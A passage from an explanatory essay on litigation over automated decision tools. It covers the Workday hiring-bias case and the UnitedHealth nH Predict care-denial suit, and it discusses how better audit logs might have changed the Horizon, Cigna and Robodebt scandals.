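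Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays privileged. This has some merit, because a company that must hand every bad result to its opponents may decide not to test, but it makes the results of little use to an applicant. If the bank wants test report T-3 to justify its approval of the tool, it should commission the test as part of the approval and keep the results in the audit trail. Its contract with the supplier should also specify who stores each applicant's score and who must produce it in a dispute.

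Documents disclosed in a lawsuit may still go unread. In another order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the plaintiffs' lawyers appeared to have gone several months without reviewing, or even downloading, whole volumes of documents. The case was continuing in July 2026, when the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's case page *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

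### UnitedHealth: who made the decision?

The second AI lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool that uses data on past patients to estimate, among other things, how long someone will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Patients and the families of patients who have died accuse UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, of using it in place of doctors to cut off payment. A judge dismissed most of their claims in February 2025. The main remaining question is whether the company kept the promise in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

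UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a different account, in which about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who decide without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators do use the tool to help schedule their reviews of whether a patient should stay.

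Even on this account, the prediction can influence the outcome. If the tool estimates a stay of 17 days and the coordinator schedules a review for day 16, a physician may get the case sooner than if the estimate had been 30 days. The physician could then decide independently, but a log of that decision alone would not show why the case came up for review when it did.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *The Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), an order of 9 March, decides which records the plaintiffs can have:

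| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works and whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions | Its source code, data and rules, and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Records of the company's AI Review Board on the tool, and the members' names | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
| Performance, pay and disciplinary records of the coordinators and medical directors who make care recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other staff at the subsidiary that runs the tool |

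The court thus gave priority to records of how people used and supervised the software. It also ordered documents from 2017 onwards, two years before UnitedHealth started using the tool, so the plaintiffs can compare staff training, incentives and denials before and after. The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the change. That rise is a good reason to look at the records, but it can't show who decided any particular case.

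The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of denials were reversed when patients appealed, a claim repeated in Zachary (2026), in *[ICYMI] Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*. Posts about the lawsuit often report this as the tool's error rate. Even if the allegation is correct, it covers only the denials that patients chose to appeal, so the overall error rate could be much lower.

UnitedHealth needed an extra month to produce the documents. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that its lawyers blamed the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting nearly nine years of records. Georgetown Law lists filings up to 18 September 2026, when the parties were still preparing the case and no court had decided whether the tool replaced doctors.

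### What a better log would have changed

**Horizon** is the case where better logging would have helped most. A log that separated the system's own reversals from the subpostmaster's would have prevented the confusion at Lepton, and a full record of what Fujitsu's staff changed would have let an expert find interference or rule it out. A tamper-evident chain could have exposed later edits, but not a bug that wrote the wrong amount. The Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and usually the prosecutor, and better logs would have achieved little while it could decide not to request them. Defendants needed a right to the audit data and the error log, and an independent expert to interpret them.

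Cigna's log was already detailed enough to show that the reviews were nominal, but patients needed to know what it contained. A denial letter stating "no doctor has opened your file" would have given them a reason to appeal, and a regulator with access to the timing data could have investigated years before the journalists did. Appeals alone are a weak remedy for small bills, because many people will pay a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble. Someone outside the company also has to check a random sample of uncontested denials.

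Better logs would not have prevented **Robodebt**, because the formula was unlawful and the people running the scheme had been told so. Recipients could appeal, and many who did won. But the scheme lacked a rule requiring the department, whenever it lost an appeal, to review every debt calculated the same way. It also lacked an independent body with the power to stop the scheme until that review was done. The department should also have had to prove each debt before collecting it.

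In the Workday case, the main obstacle so far is access to records. Some of the records the applicants want exist but are spread across many employers or protected by privilege. If each applicant had received a receipt stating which tool assessed her and what it recommended, she would not need a court's help to find out whether she was affected. Proving discrimination requires comparing many applicants, so an independent researcher would still need the combined data.

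A better log might settle the central dispute in the UnitedHealth case. It would record whether the physician saw the tool's estimate before deciding, how long the patient's file was open, and what prompted the review on that date. Evidence that the physicians never saw the estimate would be the company's best defence. The log could not show whether a patient was well enough to go home. Another doctor would have to assess that, and the patient needs that opinion before the payments stop.
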